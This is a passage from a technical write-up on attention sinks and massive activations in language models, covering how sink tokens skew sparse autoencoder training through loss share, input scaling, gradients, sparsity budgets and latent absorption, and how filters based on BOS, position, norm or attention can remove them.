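Tight clustering of sink activations has the broadest support. Besides LLaMA2-7B and Qwen3-4B, it appears in Llama-AVSR, a speech recogniser that combines a Llama model with audio and video input. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) reports very high cosine similarities between the model's three sink tokens, at positions 0, 20 and 21. LLaVA-1.5-7B, which adds image input to a language model from the Llama 2 family, has sinks among its image tokens. *See What You Are Told* (2025) reports that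 their massive activations are in coordinates 1415 and 2533, the same as in LLaMA2-7B, so training on images did not move them.

To compare the sink's direction with that of ordinary tokens, Shin and colleagues measured the cosine between the first token and the ten that follow it. The cosine fell sharply just after the sink formed, at layer 4 in LLaMA2-13B and layer 2 in Mistral-7B. In Llama-AVSR, ordinary tokens were close to orthogonal to the sinks. But random vectors in a space of this size are also nearly orthogonal. With 5,120 coordinates, their cosine is typically about 0.014 in magnitude, so a cosine near zero mostly means that the two vectors have no particular relation.

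The output-layer claim comes from *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024). A language model's last step multiplies the normalised vector by an unembedding matrix to give one score per vocabulary item. A singular value decomposition of this matrix ranks the directions of the residual stream by how strongly the scores respond to them. Cancedda calls the weakest 5% of directions the "dark" subspace (256 directions in LLaMA2-13B). The vector that the amplifying block adds to the BOS token in LLaMA2-13B lies almost entirely in this subspace, whereas a random vector would have 5% of its squared length there.

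Cancedda then tested what the dark subspace does by removing parts of the residual stream and measuring the loss on 405 English prompts. The loss dropped abruptly once the retained part included the dark directions. To find out which tokens were responsible, he replaced the removed components with those of the token at the same position in another prompt. This changes every token except BOS, whose vector is identical in all prompts. The abrupt drop disappeared, but it returned when he filtered only the BOS token. The model tolerated other removals fairly well when the dark directions were kept. Removing a different 25% of directions after layer 12 raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74.

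This is good evidence that the sink depends on its dark component, but it comes only from the three Llama 2 models. Even a dark sink activation would disrupt the output if late blocks didn't cancel it, because its length would dominate the final normalisation.

### How the direction attracts attention

A head computes a token's key as *k* = W_K RMSNorm(h), and for a sink token nearly all of the normalised vector lies on the few coordinates of *u*. Writing *C* for this set of coordinates, *h̃* for the normalised vector and *w_i* for the column of W_K that reads coordinate *i*,

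$$k_{sink} \approx \sum_{i \in C} \tilde{h}_i\, w_i.$$

With two such coordinates, the keys lie in a plane within the head's 128 dimensions, and because the ratio between the coordinates is almost fixed, they lie close to a single line in that plane. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that sink keys typically occupy only one or two dimensions. (This leaves out rotary position encoding, which also turns each key by an amount that depends on its position.)

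A fixed key is useful only if queries point towards it. Gu and colleagues separated the two factors in the score, q·k = ‖q‖‖k‖cos θ, in LLaMA3-8B. The first token's key is shorter than other tokens' keys, which makes the product of the lengths smaller, but its much larger cosine more than compensates. For example, if a query has length 10 in a head of width 128, and the sink's key has length 4 and a cosine of 0.6 with the query, the score before scaling is 24. An ordinary key of length 20 with a cosine of −0.1 gives −20. After division by √128 and exponentiation, the sink's weight is 49 times that of the ordinary token, so the sink would take half the attention in a text with 49 such tokens. The signs in this example are consistent with results from LLaMA2-7B and other models, where Sun, Chen and colleagues found that once massive activations had appeared, average scores between ordinary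 tokens were often negative, while scores towards sink tokens were slightly positive.

Whether a head has a sink depends on its queries. Sun, Canziani and colleagues plotted the queries and keys of a representative sink head and a head without one. In the sink head, ordinary queries lay closer to the sink keys than to the ordinary keys, while in the other head they were about equally far from both. The plots used t-SNE, which flattens many dimensions into two and can distort distances, so they are suggestive at best. The survey by Su and colleagues describes a more quantitative analysis called KeyDiff. Keys that were unlike the other keys in the same text received more attention in all layers and heads, with an average rank correlation of about 0.94.

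In GPT-2 small, coordinate 447 of 768 dominates the first token's activation. It reaches about 3,000 before normalisation divides it by roughly 100. Scaling this coordinate up slightly after normalisation, with the others unchanged, raises attention to the first token in 99.9% of all heads and positions from layer 4 to layer 11 (the last, counting from 0). Scaling it down lowers that attention. The 99.9% figure comes from one short prompt, though Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B show the same trend.

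The effect is so uniform because, from layer 4 on, almost every query in GPT-2 small has a positive dot product with the contribution that coordinate 447 makes to the key, while the dot products between queries and later tokens' keys are mostly negative. But the score also depends on a learned bias that GPT-2 adds to each key, which has a large effect on the first token's score because that token's key has a small norm. In head 0 of layer 7, this bias makes the first token's score negative for most queries.

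Two interventions on the direction support the same account. In Llama-AVSR, rotating a sink token's vector away from the BOS direction removed the sink, and rotation could also create a new sink. Gu and colleagues filled a text with copies of one token. In Llama and Mistral models, every position then has the same vector as the first, because the average of identical values is that same value, and so every position has massive activations. Attention concentrates on the sink direction only when few tokens have it, so the share of heads with a sink on the first token fell from 99% to 0% in LLaMA3-8B. With random tokens, the share was still 91%.

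The fixed direction also gives each head a nearly constant value vector for its sinks. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that, in LLaMA2-7B with the prompt "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", the two sink tokens ("Summer" and the first full stop) added almost the same vector to the attention output at every position. This vector is small but may not be negligible. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that the value vectors of sink tokens point against those of ordinary tokens, and that perplexity rises steadily as the sink tokens' value vectors are shrunk. If so, a head that attends to its sink is not completely inactive, because the sink's value vector cancels some of what the ordinary tokens contribute.

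### Ordinary tokens overlap with the sink direction

Ordinary tokens also have a component in the sink's coordinates. In GPT-2 small, the feed-forward weights that write to coordinate 447 act on every position, and they also raise that coordinate on later tokens, though far less. In Gemma 2 2B, a learned scaling after each block multiplies coordinate 334 by about six in most layers, for all tokens. The overlap is larger in Qwen2.5-Omni, which accepts text, images and sound. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that the sink coordinates 458 and 2570 are large on a wide range of tokens. A test for sinks based on these coordinates therefore picked out many tokens, including image tokens with meaningful content, while a stricter test picked out only one.

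After the sharp fall described above, Shin and colleagues found that the cosine between ordinary tokens and the first token tended to rise through the remaining layers. The first token's vector hardly turned, so the ordinary tokens' vectors must have turned towards it. They used this pattern to save computation by updating only a third of the tokens in a given layer. In nearly every layer, updating the tokens most orthogonal to the sink gave lower perplexity than updating the least orthogonal ones. The angle to the sink therefore seems to carry some information about which tokens still need updating in a layer.

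Ordinary tokens also form a cluster, but a much looser one than the sinks' cluster. In GPT-2 small, the cosine between two ordinary tokens' activations is often above 0.5, whereas the cosine between two random vectors with 768 coordinates is typically within 0.04 of zero. The formula 1/(1 + ε²) gives 0.5 when ε = 1, so these activations behave as if each had a shared part and a remainder of equal length. The shared part also helps explain why tokens attend to the sink. If most ordinary tokens have a common component, their queries have one too, and a head can use a single alignment between that component and the sink's key for most tokens.

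A direction can share its largest coordinates with the sink direction and still be at a wide angle to it. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) describes another direction that persists through the residual stream and that feed-forward gates use as a reference. Its cosine with the first token's direction is 0.04 to 0.17 in the middle of the network, and at most 0.27 with the related sink directions. In some SwiGLU models, however, its largest coordinates are the ones that hold massive activations. A unit vector spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates has a magnitude of 0.016 in each. A value of 0.2 on one sink coordinate would therefore stand out, but the vector would still be about 78 degrees from that axis.

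### The search for a second sink direction

Sinks that form late are the most likely to have a second direction. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, studied long mathematical reasoning texts in 11 model families and found such sinks in the Qwen2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ models. In DeepSeek-14B, a Qwen2.5 model that DeepSeek fine-tuned for reasoning, they occurred as late as position 9,530 in the text. These tokens had ordinary norms until a feed-forward block in layer 22 turned them into sinks. The sinks lasted between 2 and 22 layers.

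Wong and colleagues found that the vectors entering the block at layer 22 had low similarity to the BOS token, but the vectors leaving it were almost fully aligned with that token. They also computed the main directions of variation among 250 of these input vectors and passed them through the block one at a time. These directions are orthogonal by construction, yet the block mapped the leading ones to the same sink direction.

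The wider survey is partly circular because it counted a token as a sink only if its cosine similarity with the BOS token exceeded 0.95, so it would have missed sinks in any other direction. But the rule came from an earlier check, in which the researchers located sinks by their attention weights in DeepSeek-14B, DeepSeek-32B and Qwen3-32B. Those sinks had norms at least ten times the average and pointed in a direction similar to the BOS token's. The evidence for a single direction is considerably better for these three models than for the rest.

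Late sinks with larger norms also attracted more attention and lasted longer. This fits the decomposition, even though RMSNorm removes the norm. When *c* is small, ε is larger, so the normalised vector lies further from *u* and later blocks need to add less to turn it away completely. A token stays above the 0.95 threshold only while its remainder is shorter than about a third of *c*.

The best candidate for a second sink direction comes from Cancedda's results on LLaMA2-13B, where some tokens besides BOS receive steady attention from many later tokens. He selected 12,236 such cases, about 3% of all combinations of token and layer. From around layer 13, their vectors lay increasingly in the dark subspace, but their cosine with the BOS token stayed close to zero, so they seem to occupy a different part of it. Cancedda leaves open whether these tokens are sinks at all. His threshold was an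 average attention of only 1.8%, which a token with useful content could easily reach. Massive activations in LLaMA2-13B occur only on the first token, so these tokens probably lack the extreme norms of sink activations.

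## What sink tokens do to training when they are kept

Suppose a researcher trains an SAE on 1,024-token sequences. The first activation in each sequence is a sink with norm 100, and every other activation has norm 1. All figures in this example are derived from these assumptions, not measured.

A ratio of 100 is realistic for LLaMA2-7B but high for some other models. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, a post from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that activations at the start of sequences were 54.84 times as long as ordinary ones in Qwen2.5-3B and 13.72 times as long in Gemma-2-2b.

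### The sink's share of the loss

An SAE that outputs zero has a loss equal to the total squared norm of its inputs. For one sequence this is

$$100^2 + 1{,}023 \times 1^2 = 11{,}023,$$

and the sink accounts for 10,000 of it, or about 91%. Reconstructing the sink perfectly and ignoring everything else removes 91% of the loss, while reconstructing every ordinary token perfectly and ignoring the sink removes 9%.

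The imbalance is much larger for a single latent. Suppose a useful latent is active on 1% of ordinary tokens and explains a component of length 0.3 on each. It reduces the squared error by about 10 × 0.09 = 0.9 per sequence. A latent that points along the sink reduces it by up to 10,000, around 11,000 times as much, so the autoencoder should learn the sink's direction first.

The share depends heavily on the norm ratio and sequence length. The table also gives the root-mean-square and mean norms, which matter for input scaling.

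| Sink norm | Tokens per sequence | Sink's share of squared norm | Root-mean-square norm | Mean norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,024 | 90.7% | 3.28 | 1.10 |
| 54.84 (as in Qwen2.5-3B) | 1,024 | 74.6% | 1.98 | 1.05 |
| 13.72 (as in Gemma-2-2b) | 1,024 | 15.5% | 1.09 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 128 | 98.7% | 8.90 | 1.77 |

With Gemma's ratio, the sink causes minor problems at most. Shorter sequences make these problems worse because a larger share of the tokens are first tokens. Bussmann and colleagues used sequences of 128 tokens in their BatchTopK experiments.

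### Input scaling

Researchers usually multiply all activations by one constant before training, so that the same settings work for different models and layers. Templeton and colleagues chose the constant so that the average squared norm equals *d*, the number of coordinates, which is equivalent to dividing by the root-mean-square norm up to a fixed factor of √d. In *Training SAEs*, a guide for practitioners, Stevens recommends an average norm of √d instead. Without sinks, the two rules give nearly the same result.

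When sink tokens are kept, they shrink ordinary tokens during normalization, and the effect is larger when activations are divided by their root-mean-square norm than by their mean norm. Suppose one token in every 1,024 is a sink with norm 100 and the rest have norm 1. The root-mean-square norm is √(11,023/1,024) ≈ 3.28, so dividing by it leaves ordinary tokens at less than a third of their intended length. The mean norm is 1,123/1,024 ≈ 1.10, so dividing by it makes them only 9% shorter.

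An L1 penalty turns this into a loss of latents. As in the earlier two-dimensional example, the penalty lowers the value of a latent that is active alone by λ/2, so the latent stays off if the component it explains is shorter than that. Templeton and colleagues used λ = 5, which gives a cut-off of 2.5. Take *d* = 4,096, so that ordinary tokens should have length 64, and consider a component that makes up 10% of an ordinary token's length:

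| Scaling | Length of ordinary token | Length of component | Latent's value under L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sinks in the data | 64 | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| Mean norm, sinks kept | 58.4 | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| Root-mean-square norm, sinks kept | 19.5 | 1.95 | 0 |

In the last row, the SAE loses every component shorter than about 13% of an ordinary token's length, compared with 4% in the first row. A researcher can undo this by dividing λ by 3.28. Templeton and colleagues point out that their coefficient is meaningful only relative to their normalisation. The risk comes from copying a coefficient from a recipe whose data had no sinks, or from using the same coefficient for layers before and after the sinks form.

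JumpReLU is even more sensitive to input scale. With a fixed penalty λ for each active latent, keeping a latent active lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than λ. Dividing the inputs by *s* divides that reduction by *s*², which is 10.8 for root-mean-square scaling and 1.2 for mean scaling. The thresholds are learned and can adapt to inputs with smaller norms, but their starting values and the width of the window in which they receive a gradient are usually fixed. TopK and BatchTopK only rank activations, so multiplying every input by the same constant doesn't change which latents they select, as long as the encoder biases are zero.

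### The decoder bias

Some recipes start the decoder bias at zero, as Stevens suggests, and others start it at the mean or geometric median of the activations. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all activations.

If we assume for simplicity that the ordinary activations average to zero, the mean of the data is 100/1,024 ≈ 0.098 along the sink's direction. Subtracting this mean adds about 1% to the squared norm of an ordinary token, and training can correct the offset quickly. With 128-token sequences, the mean rises to 0.78, and subtracting it adds 61%.

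Sink tokens barely move the geometric median. It minimizes total distance to the activations, so each activation pulls on it with the same strength however far away it is. One sink among 1,023 ordinary tokens displaces the median by roughly 1/1,023, or 0.001. In 128-token sequences the displacement is still only 0.008. Naihin and Stambler start their decoder bias at the geometric median. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) do the same in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, and found that it works better than the mean on certain models.

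Simon and colleagues studied a different kind of outlier, a large constant offset that all tokens share. At initialisation, latents that point away from this offset receive a negative input on every token and never activate. They measure the offset's severity as γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where μ is the mean activation and σ holds the standard deviation of each coordinate. With 100,000 test activations, the predicted share of latents that die this way is Φ(−4.26/γ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the running example, γ is 0.098/3.28 ≈ 0.03, and the formula predicts essentially no deaths. A rare sink hardly shifts the mean, however large its norm, so the paper's high death rates (over 70% for the protein model AlphaFold3) don't apply to it.

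### Gradients, clipping and Adam

For one token, let r = x̂ − x be the reconstruction error, and let *w_i* and *d_i* be the encoder row and decoder direction of an active latent *i*. The squared-error loss has the gradients

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} = 2\,(r \cdot d_i)\,(x - b_{dec}), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b_{enc,i}} = 2\,(r \cdot d_i).$$

A token's gradient on the encoder weights is proportional to its error times its distance from the decoder bias, which for a sink is almost the same as its norm. Before the SAE has learned anything, the error is also proportional to the norm. A sink with 100 times the norm of an ordinary token therefore has 100 × 100 = 10,000 times the gradient on the encoder weights, but only 100 times the gradient on the encoder bias. Even when the sink's relative error has fallen to 1% of an ordinary token's, its gradient on the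 encoder weights is still 100 times as large.

Two measurements support parts of this derivation. On synthetic data, Simon and colleagues found that the ratio of the encoder's gradient to the encoder bias's gradient grew linearly with the length of the shared offset. In a standard SAE, Naihin and Stambler found a median gradient ratio of 1.6 to 2.0 between the quarter of tokens with the largest norms and the quarter with the smallest. Reweighting the loss to make the gradients equal closed only 1.9–6.8% of the gap in probing accuracy between that SAE and their alternative encoder, so unequal gradients did little harm there. That result may not hold for sinks, because a ratio of 2 is far below 10,000.

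A batch of 4,096 tokens contains about four sinks. Their gradients are almost identical and add up to around 40,000 times the length of one ordinary token's gradient. The 4,092 ordinary gradients add up to at most 4,092 times that length, and only about 64 times if their directions are unrelated. Gradient clipping rescales the whole gradient whenever its length exceeds a limit (Stevens uses 1), so it would shrink the ordinary tokens' contribution between 10 and 600 times more than in a batch without sinks.

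This sounds worse than it is, because nearly all SAE recipes use the Adam optimiser. Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient *g* and one of its square:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2,$$

and it moves the parameter by the learning rate times m/√v. If clipping shrinks every gradient by the same factor at every step, the factor cancels. Shuffled batches contain four sinks on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and fewer than 2% contain none, so the factor is fairly steady. A latent that is inactive on the sink receives no gradient from it at all and trains almost normally.

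Rare spikes cause the trouble, for example when a full stop turns into a sink in only a few texts. Suppose a parameter's gradient is normally 1 but is 10,000 for a single step. With β₂ = 0.999, which chanind-goodfire used, *v* jumps to about 0.001 × 10⁸ = 100,000, and the next steps are √100,000 ≈ 316 times smaller than usual. The spike's contribution to *v* takes about 11,500 steps to decay to 1, which is nearly a tenth of a 500-million-token run with this batch size. With β₂ = 0.99, which Bussmann and colleagues used, steps are at first about 1,000 times smaller than usual, but the slowdown passes in 1,400 steps.

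Clipping helps in this case. If an ordinary batch has a gradient of length 1 and the limit is also 1, clipping reduces the spike to the length of an ordinary gradient before it reaches Adam's averages. However, the ordinary tokens in the batch with the spike then contribute almost nothing to the clipped gradient.

### The sparsity budget under BatchTopK

BatchTopK makes all tokens in a batch compete for the same slots. With 4,096 tokens and *k* = 80, there are 327,680 slots. A dictionary of 65,536 latents allows each sink to claim at most 65,536 of them, so four sinks could claim

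$$\frac{4 \times 65{,}536}{327{,}680} = 80\%.$$

Each ordinary token would then have an average of 16 active latents instead of the 80 the researcher asked for. This is the largest possible reduction, because it requires every latent to respond positively to the sink.

At random initialisation, about 49% of latents are selected on a sink token. The inner product of an activation *x* of dimension *d* with a random direction of length 1 is approximately normal, with mean zero and standard deviation ‖x‖/√d. For *d* = 4,096, the standard deviation is 1/64 ≈ 0.016 for an ordinary token and 1.56 for the sink. The cut-off for the top 327,680 activations is near 0.050, which is more than three standard deviations above the mean for an ordinary token but only 0.03 for the sink. The four sinks therefore take 39% of all slots, leaving ordinary tokens with about 49 latents each. The cut-off is only about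 5% higher than it would be without sinks.

The sink's share of the slots grows with the dictionary. With 16,384 latents and the same *k*, the limit is 20% and the share at initialisation is about 10%. The share can reach 100% when sequences are short. Bussmann and colleagues trained a dictionary of 24,576 latents with *k* = 32 on 128-token sequences, so each batch had 131,072 slots and 32 first tokens. If those first tokens had a norm of 100 and half the dictionary responded to each, they would produce 393,216 candidates for those slots, and ordinary tokens would start with no active latents.

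A large number of active latents also produces a bad reconstruction. Many recipes initialise the encoder as the transpose of the decoder. With *n* random directions, half of them active, the reconstruction is then

$$\hat{x} \approx \frac{n}{2d}\,x = \frac{65{,}536}{8{,}192}\,x = 8x,$$

plus some noise in other directions. The SAE begins by reconstructing the sink at eight times its true length, with a squared error of about 570,000, which is 57 times the error of outputting zero. Naihin and Stambler start the encoder of their standard SAE at a tenth of the decoder's transpose. In the running example that would reduce the factor from 8 to 0.8 and the squared error to about 1,200, so a small starting encoder is a cheap protection against the worst of the early loss.

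Naihin and Stambler have evidence that this competition matters in a trained SAE. Most latents in their standard BatchTopK dictionary had no counterpart in the alternative dictionary, and 86% of the activations of these unmatched latents fell on the quarter of tokens with the largest norms. But sinks make up far less than a quarter of all tokens, so this is evidence about high-norm tokens in general.

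### TopK, L1 and JumpReLU

Under per-token TopK, each token has exactly *k* slots, so the sink cannot take slots from other tokens. The four sinks use 320 of the 327,680 slots, or 0.1%. Apart from the effect of the encoder biases, the sink's norm doesn't change which latents are selected for it. The initial overshoot also disappears, because the 80 best-aligned random latents reconstruct only about a fifth of the sink's norm.

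Norm still matters under TopK because it skews the loss and the gradients as much as before. In Naihin and Stambler's tests, an encoder that depends less on norm had an advantage of 11.8 points of probing accuracy under BatchTopK, but only 5 to 7 points under per-token TopK. Competition between tokens for latents, which per-token TopK removes, may therefore explain around half of the BatchTopK gap. I wouldn't put much weight on that estimate, though, because the advantage was 12 to 14 points under AbsTopK, which also gives each token a fixed number of latents but ranks them by absolute value.

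An L1 penalty sets an absolute cut-off of λ/2 rather than a shared budget, and that cut-off is tiny relative to a sink. A component that makes up 1% of the sink has length 1, the same as an entire ordinary token, so it easily justifies its own latent. The penalty therefore allows many more latents on the sink than on other tokens.

JumpReLU has the same weakness and another one. The sparsity penalty trains a latent's threshold only on tokens where the latent's input is within a narrow window around that threshold. Bussmann and colleagues used a window setting of 0.001. On the sink, most inputs are around 1.5 in size, far outside such a window, so the penalty on active latents has almost no effect there and only the reconstruction error can switch these latents off. Naihin and Stambler could not measure this at a comparable sparsity. Over a 30-fold range of penalties, their JumpReLU SAE's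 L0 stayed in the thousands, far above the target of 80.

Sink tokens can also take up part of the sparsity budget during tuning. Researchers who use L1 or JumpReLU usually adjust the penalty until the average L0 reaches a target. If half of 65,536 latents are active on one token in 1,024, that token alone adds 32 to the average. A researcher aiming for an average of 80 would strengthen the penalty until ordinary tokens have about 48 active latents.

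### How one latent can absorb the sink

All this assumes an SAE that hasn't yet learned the sink, which is about the easiest thing in the data to learn. The sink's activation is *c·u* plus a short remainder, with the same *u* every time, so one latent can represent *c·u* exactly. For example, a latent with decoder direction *u*, encoder row 1.005·*u* and encoder bias −0.5 returns 1.005 × 100 − 0.5 = 100 for a sink with *c* = 100. It stays at zero for an ordinary token unless that token's component along *u* exceeds about 0.5. If *c* rises by 5%, the latent's value rises with it, and the error is only 0.025.

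The encoder bias is useful because it keeps the sink latent inactive on ordinary tokens. The decoder bias can't be used to reconstruct the sink activation, because it would add the same vector to every ordinary token.

Absorption should also be fast. Bussmann and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0003, at which Adam can move a weight by about 0.0003 per step. The largest coordinate of *u* in LLaMA2-7B is about 0.86, so a latent that starts near zero in that coordinate needs about 2,900 steps to align with *u*. That is 12 million tokens, around 1% of the billion tokens in their runs. Simon and colleagues found a similar figure in experiments where every parameter received updates of equal size. Latents captured a shared offset within a few thousand steps whatever its length, while the bias had barely started to move for the longest offsets. Latents are faster because their weights are multiplied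 by the input, so a small change in a weight has a large effect when the input vector is long.

The other latents can stop firing on the sink even sooner. While the reconstruction's norm is too large, the gradient lowers the activation of every latent that contributes to it. Changing an encoder row by −0.016 along *u* switches off a typical latent on the sink, which takes about 30 steps at the same learning rate. This change hardly affects ordinary tokens, which have only a small component along *u*. However, Adam scales each weight's update separately, so it also shifts the rest of the row by up to 0.009 per weight, compared with a typical weight of 0.016. This does little damage in the first 30 steps because the rows are still close to random.

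Simon and colleagues saw lasting damage from a similar process. After some latents captured the shared offset, their activations fell, and other latents dropped below zero on all inputs and died. Sinks should kill latents much less often, because a latent that drops below zero on a sink can still be active on the other 1,023 tokens.

The best direct evidence for absorption is that Bussmann and colleagues' BatchTopK SAEs evidently learned to use very few latents on the BOS token. This evidence is weaker than it looks because their recipe appears to normalise every activation before it reaches the SAE. If so, the BOS activation was easy to represent but no longer had an extremely large norm, and the experiment didn't test recovery from the crowded start derived above.

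The findings on high-norm tokens in general are consistent with this. Those tokens make up a quarter of all tokens and point in many different directions, so they can't share one latent. Sinks have much larger norms, but they vary so little that a few latents can represent them.

### What remains after absorption

The clearest lasting effect is on input scaling. The researcher computes the scaling constant once, before training, so it stays the same even after the SAE learns to reconstruct the sink. With root-mean-square scaling, the activation vectors of ordinary tokens remain 3.28 times too short throughout training, and an L1 or JumpReLU penalty copied from another setup remains too strong for them.

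The sink also requires unusual precision. If the SAE explains 77% of the variance of ordinary tokens, as Naihin and Stambler's did for their data, each one has a squared error of about 0.23. To match that on the sink, the SAE needs a relative error of √0.23/100, or about 0.5%. One Adam step of 0.0003 in every coordinate of the decoder direction can move the reconstruction by 100 × 0.0003 × √4,096 ≈ 1.9, for a squared error of 3.7. So the sink's latent may never fully converge at a constant learning rate. Even then, the sink accounts for less than 2% of the loss, and the usual decay of the learning rate towards zero should remove most of this error.

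The size of the remainder depends on the model. With a BOS token, the first activation never varies, and one latent can reconstruct all of it. In a model without a BOS token, or with sinks on full stops, the remainder varies. If it has length 5, or 5% of the sink, leaving it unexplained would give the sink about 10% of the remaining loss, and explaining 77% of the remainder would reduce that share to 2.4%. A remainder of length 5 still produces activations five times as large as an ordinary token's, so under BatchTopK the sink can keep more than its fair share of slots.

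Sink tokens permanently take up little of the autoencoder's capacity. A sink that needs one latent uses one of 65,536 directions and four of 327,680 slots per batch. I expect keeping the sink to do little lasting harm if the model has a BOS token, the scaling is sensible and the training run is long. I am less confident about short runs, wide dictionaries with a small *k*, and models whose sinks appear only occasionally.

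No published training log seems to show sinks destabilising SAE training in a language model. The nearest report is a debugging note by the OSU NLP Group on Bird-MAE, where a single coordinate dominated the activations. The group moved the recording point from the raw residual stream to just after a normalisation layer, which suppressed the outlier, and SAE training then worked normally. But the note describes an outlier coordinate, not a rare token, and such an outlier could equally be the shared offset that Simon and colleagues studied.

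## How sink tokens are found and removed

The language model processes the whole text, including sink tokens, and a filter then selects which tokens' activations go into the SAE's training data. All six filters below output a yes or no for each token, but they use different inputs.

| Filter | Input | Drops a token if | Misses | Drops by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | Token ids | it is the BOS token | Sinks on any other token | BOS tokens that aren't sinks |
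| Position | Positions | it comes first, or among the first few | Later sinks | Ordinary early tokens |
| Special tokens | Token ids | its id is on the tokeniser's special list | Sinks on words, full stops and line breaks | Informative chat markers |
| Norm | Activations | its norm exceeds a multiple of the median norm | Sinks with small norms | Very long ordinary tokens |
| Massive coordinates | Activations | a few known coordinates hold most of its squared length | Sinks without massive activations | Ordinary tokens with large values there |
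| Attention received | Attention weights | many heads attend to it | Sinks that divide the attention among themselves | Tokens that heads attend to for their content |

### BOS tokens and first positions

When every sequence starts with a BOS token, the BOS filter and the first-position filter drop the same activation. If a sequence starts with another token, only the first-position filter drops that token's activation.

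A researcher might instead leave the BOS token out of the model's input, but this usually only moves the sink to the first word. Peng, Li and colleagues tested this on several Llama and Mistral models in *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026). They used Gu and colleagues' sink rate, the share of heads, across all layers, that give a position more than 0.3 of their attention. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first position's sink rate was 93.7% with a BOS token and 89.4% without one. From the third layer onwards, the two rates were 95.39% and 95.35%. Subtracting the published averages shows that, with a BOS token, about 37% of heads in the first layer and 99% in the second had a sink on the first position, while practically none did in either layer without one. The model therefore needed only two layers to turn an ordinary first token into a sink. Leaving out the BOS token also raised the model's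 loss from 2.66 to 2.79, so an SAE would train on activations from a model that predicts slightly worse than usual.

In Mistral-7B, by contrast, removing the BOS token cut the sink rate at the first position from 87.5% to 1.9%, and the loss fell slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39. Peng and colleagues attribute this to sliding-window attention, which prevents later tokens from attending to the BOS token during training, so the model never learns to form a sink from position alone. But this sink rate covers only the first position, and there may still be sinks later in the text, since Sun, Chen and colleagues also found massive activations on Mistral's delimiters.

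Qwen and Pythia models have no BOS token, so a BOS filter removes nothing, even though nearly every token in Qwen's vocabulary becomes a sink when it comes first. Dropping the first position works for these models.

Dropping the first few positions is a more cautious version of the same rule. An MIT HAN Lab blog post describes Llama-2's heads attending heavily to "the very first tokens", in the plural. Peng and colleagues also measured the length of the first layer's attention output in Llama-3.1-8B, which they think is the signal that later gets amplified. It declines gradually, from 0.87 at the first position to 0.82 at the second, 0.79 at the third and 0.59 by position 64. The massive activations themselves are confined to particular tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, for example, the second sink is the first full stop or line break, which could be anywhere in the text. Dropping four positions removes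 only 0.4% of a 1,024-token sequence, but 6% of a 64-token one. It also means the SAE never trains on the openings of texts.

A first-position filter can also fail when the chat template and the tokeniser both add a BOS token, which is a common bug. In Llama models the two BOS tokens have identical activations, so both are sinks, but the filter removes only one of them. Filtering out all BOS tokens removes both. The bug is easy to overlook because a second BOS token has little effect on the loss, which rose only from 2.66 to 2.68 in Llama-3.1-8B.

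### Packed documents, padding and chat templates

SAE training code often joins documents into one long stream and cuts it into blocks of equal length. Suppose each document has 1,000 tokens plus a BOS token in front, and each block has 2,048 tokens. A block then contains about two BOS tokens, but only about one block in 1,000 starts with one. In nearly all the others, the first token comes from the middle of a document. That token becomes the sink, and a BOS filter keeps it while dropping about two tokens that may not be sinks. The right rule here is to drop the first position of each block.

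If the model uses a document mask, which prevents tokens from attending to earlier documents in the same block, the filter has to drop the first token of every document as well as the first token of the block. Under this mask, each document's first token attends only to itself, as if it came first in the block. Peng and colleagues cite an experiment in which blocking a mid-sequence token from attending to earlier positions was enough to make it a sink.

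Left padding causes a similar problem. Some code pads short texts on the left to a common length and masks the padding. The first real token, which might be at position 30, can then attend only to itself, so it becomes the sink. A filter that drops the first position removes a padding token and leaves the sink in the data. The filter needs to count from the first unmasked token.

Chat data usually comes as separate conversations, each wrapped in a template with special tokens that mark the turns. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Block*, argue that SAEs for chat models should train on these conversations one at a time, because packing them into blocks lets tokens in one conversation attend to the unrelated one before it. Their method reached a log-scaled reconstruction error of 0.65, compared with 5.20 for a packed baseline. But the error measure doesn't correct for norm, so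 poorly reconstructed sinks could account for much of that gap.

Dropping all special tokens removes the first-position sink from Qwen chat data but not from plain text. Qwen has no BOS token, so the rule catches this sink only when the chat template puts a special turn-opening marker first. This matters for mixed training data, such as the mix of about 70% pretraining text and 30% chat that *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) used to train SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

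The rule also removes tokens that researchers may want to study. Li and colleagues deliberately keep special tokens in the training data and report that changing those tokens' activations through the SAE can improve the model's answers. The persona project compares models at the last token of the chat template, just before the reply begins, because that position holds rich information about the reply. A filter that dropped the whole template would leave the SAE untrained at that position.

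Position filters also miss sinks that form at full stops and those that Wong and colleagues observed thousands of tokens into a reasoning text. Finding these sinks requires a filter that uses activations or attention weights.

### The norm filter

A norm filter keeps token *i* only if

$$\|x_i\| \le t \cdot \mathrm{median}_j\,\|x_j\|,$$

where the median covers many tokens at the same layer and *t* is a multiple such as 10. Take ten tokens with norms 18, 19, 20, 20, 21, 22, 23, 24, 60 and 3,000. Only the last is a sink. With *t* = 10, the choice of "typical" norm decides whether the filter works:

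| Typical norm | Value | Threshold | Tokens dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 21.5 | 215 | The sink |
| Mean | 322.7 | 3,227 | None |
| Root-mean-square | 949 | 9,490 | None |

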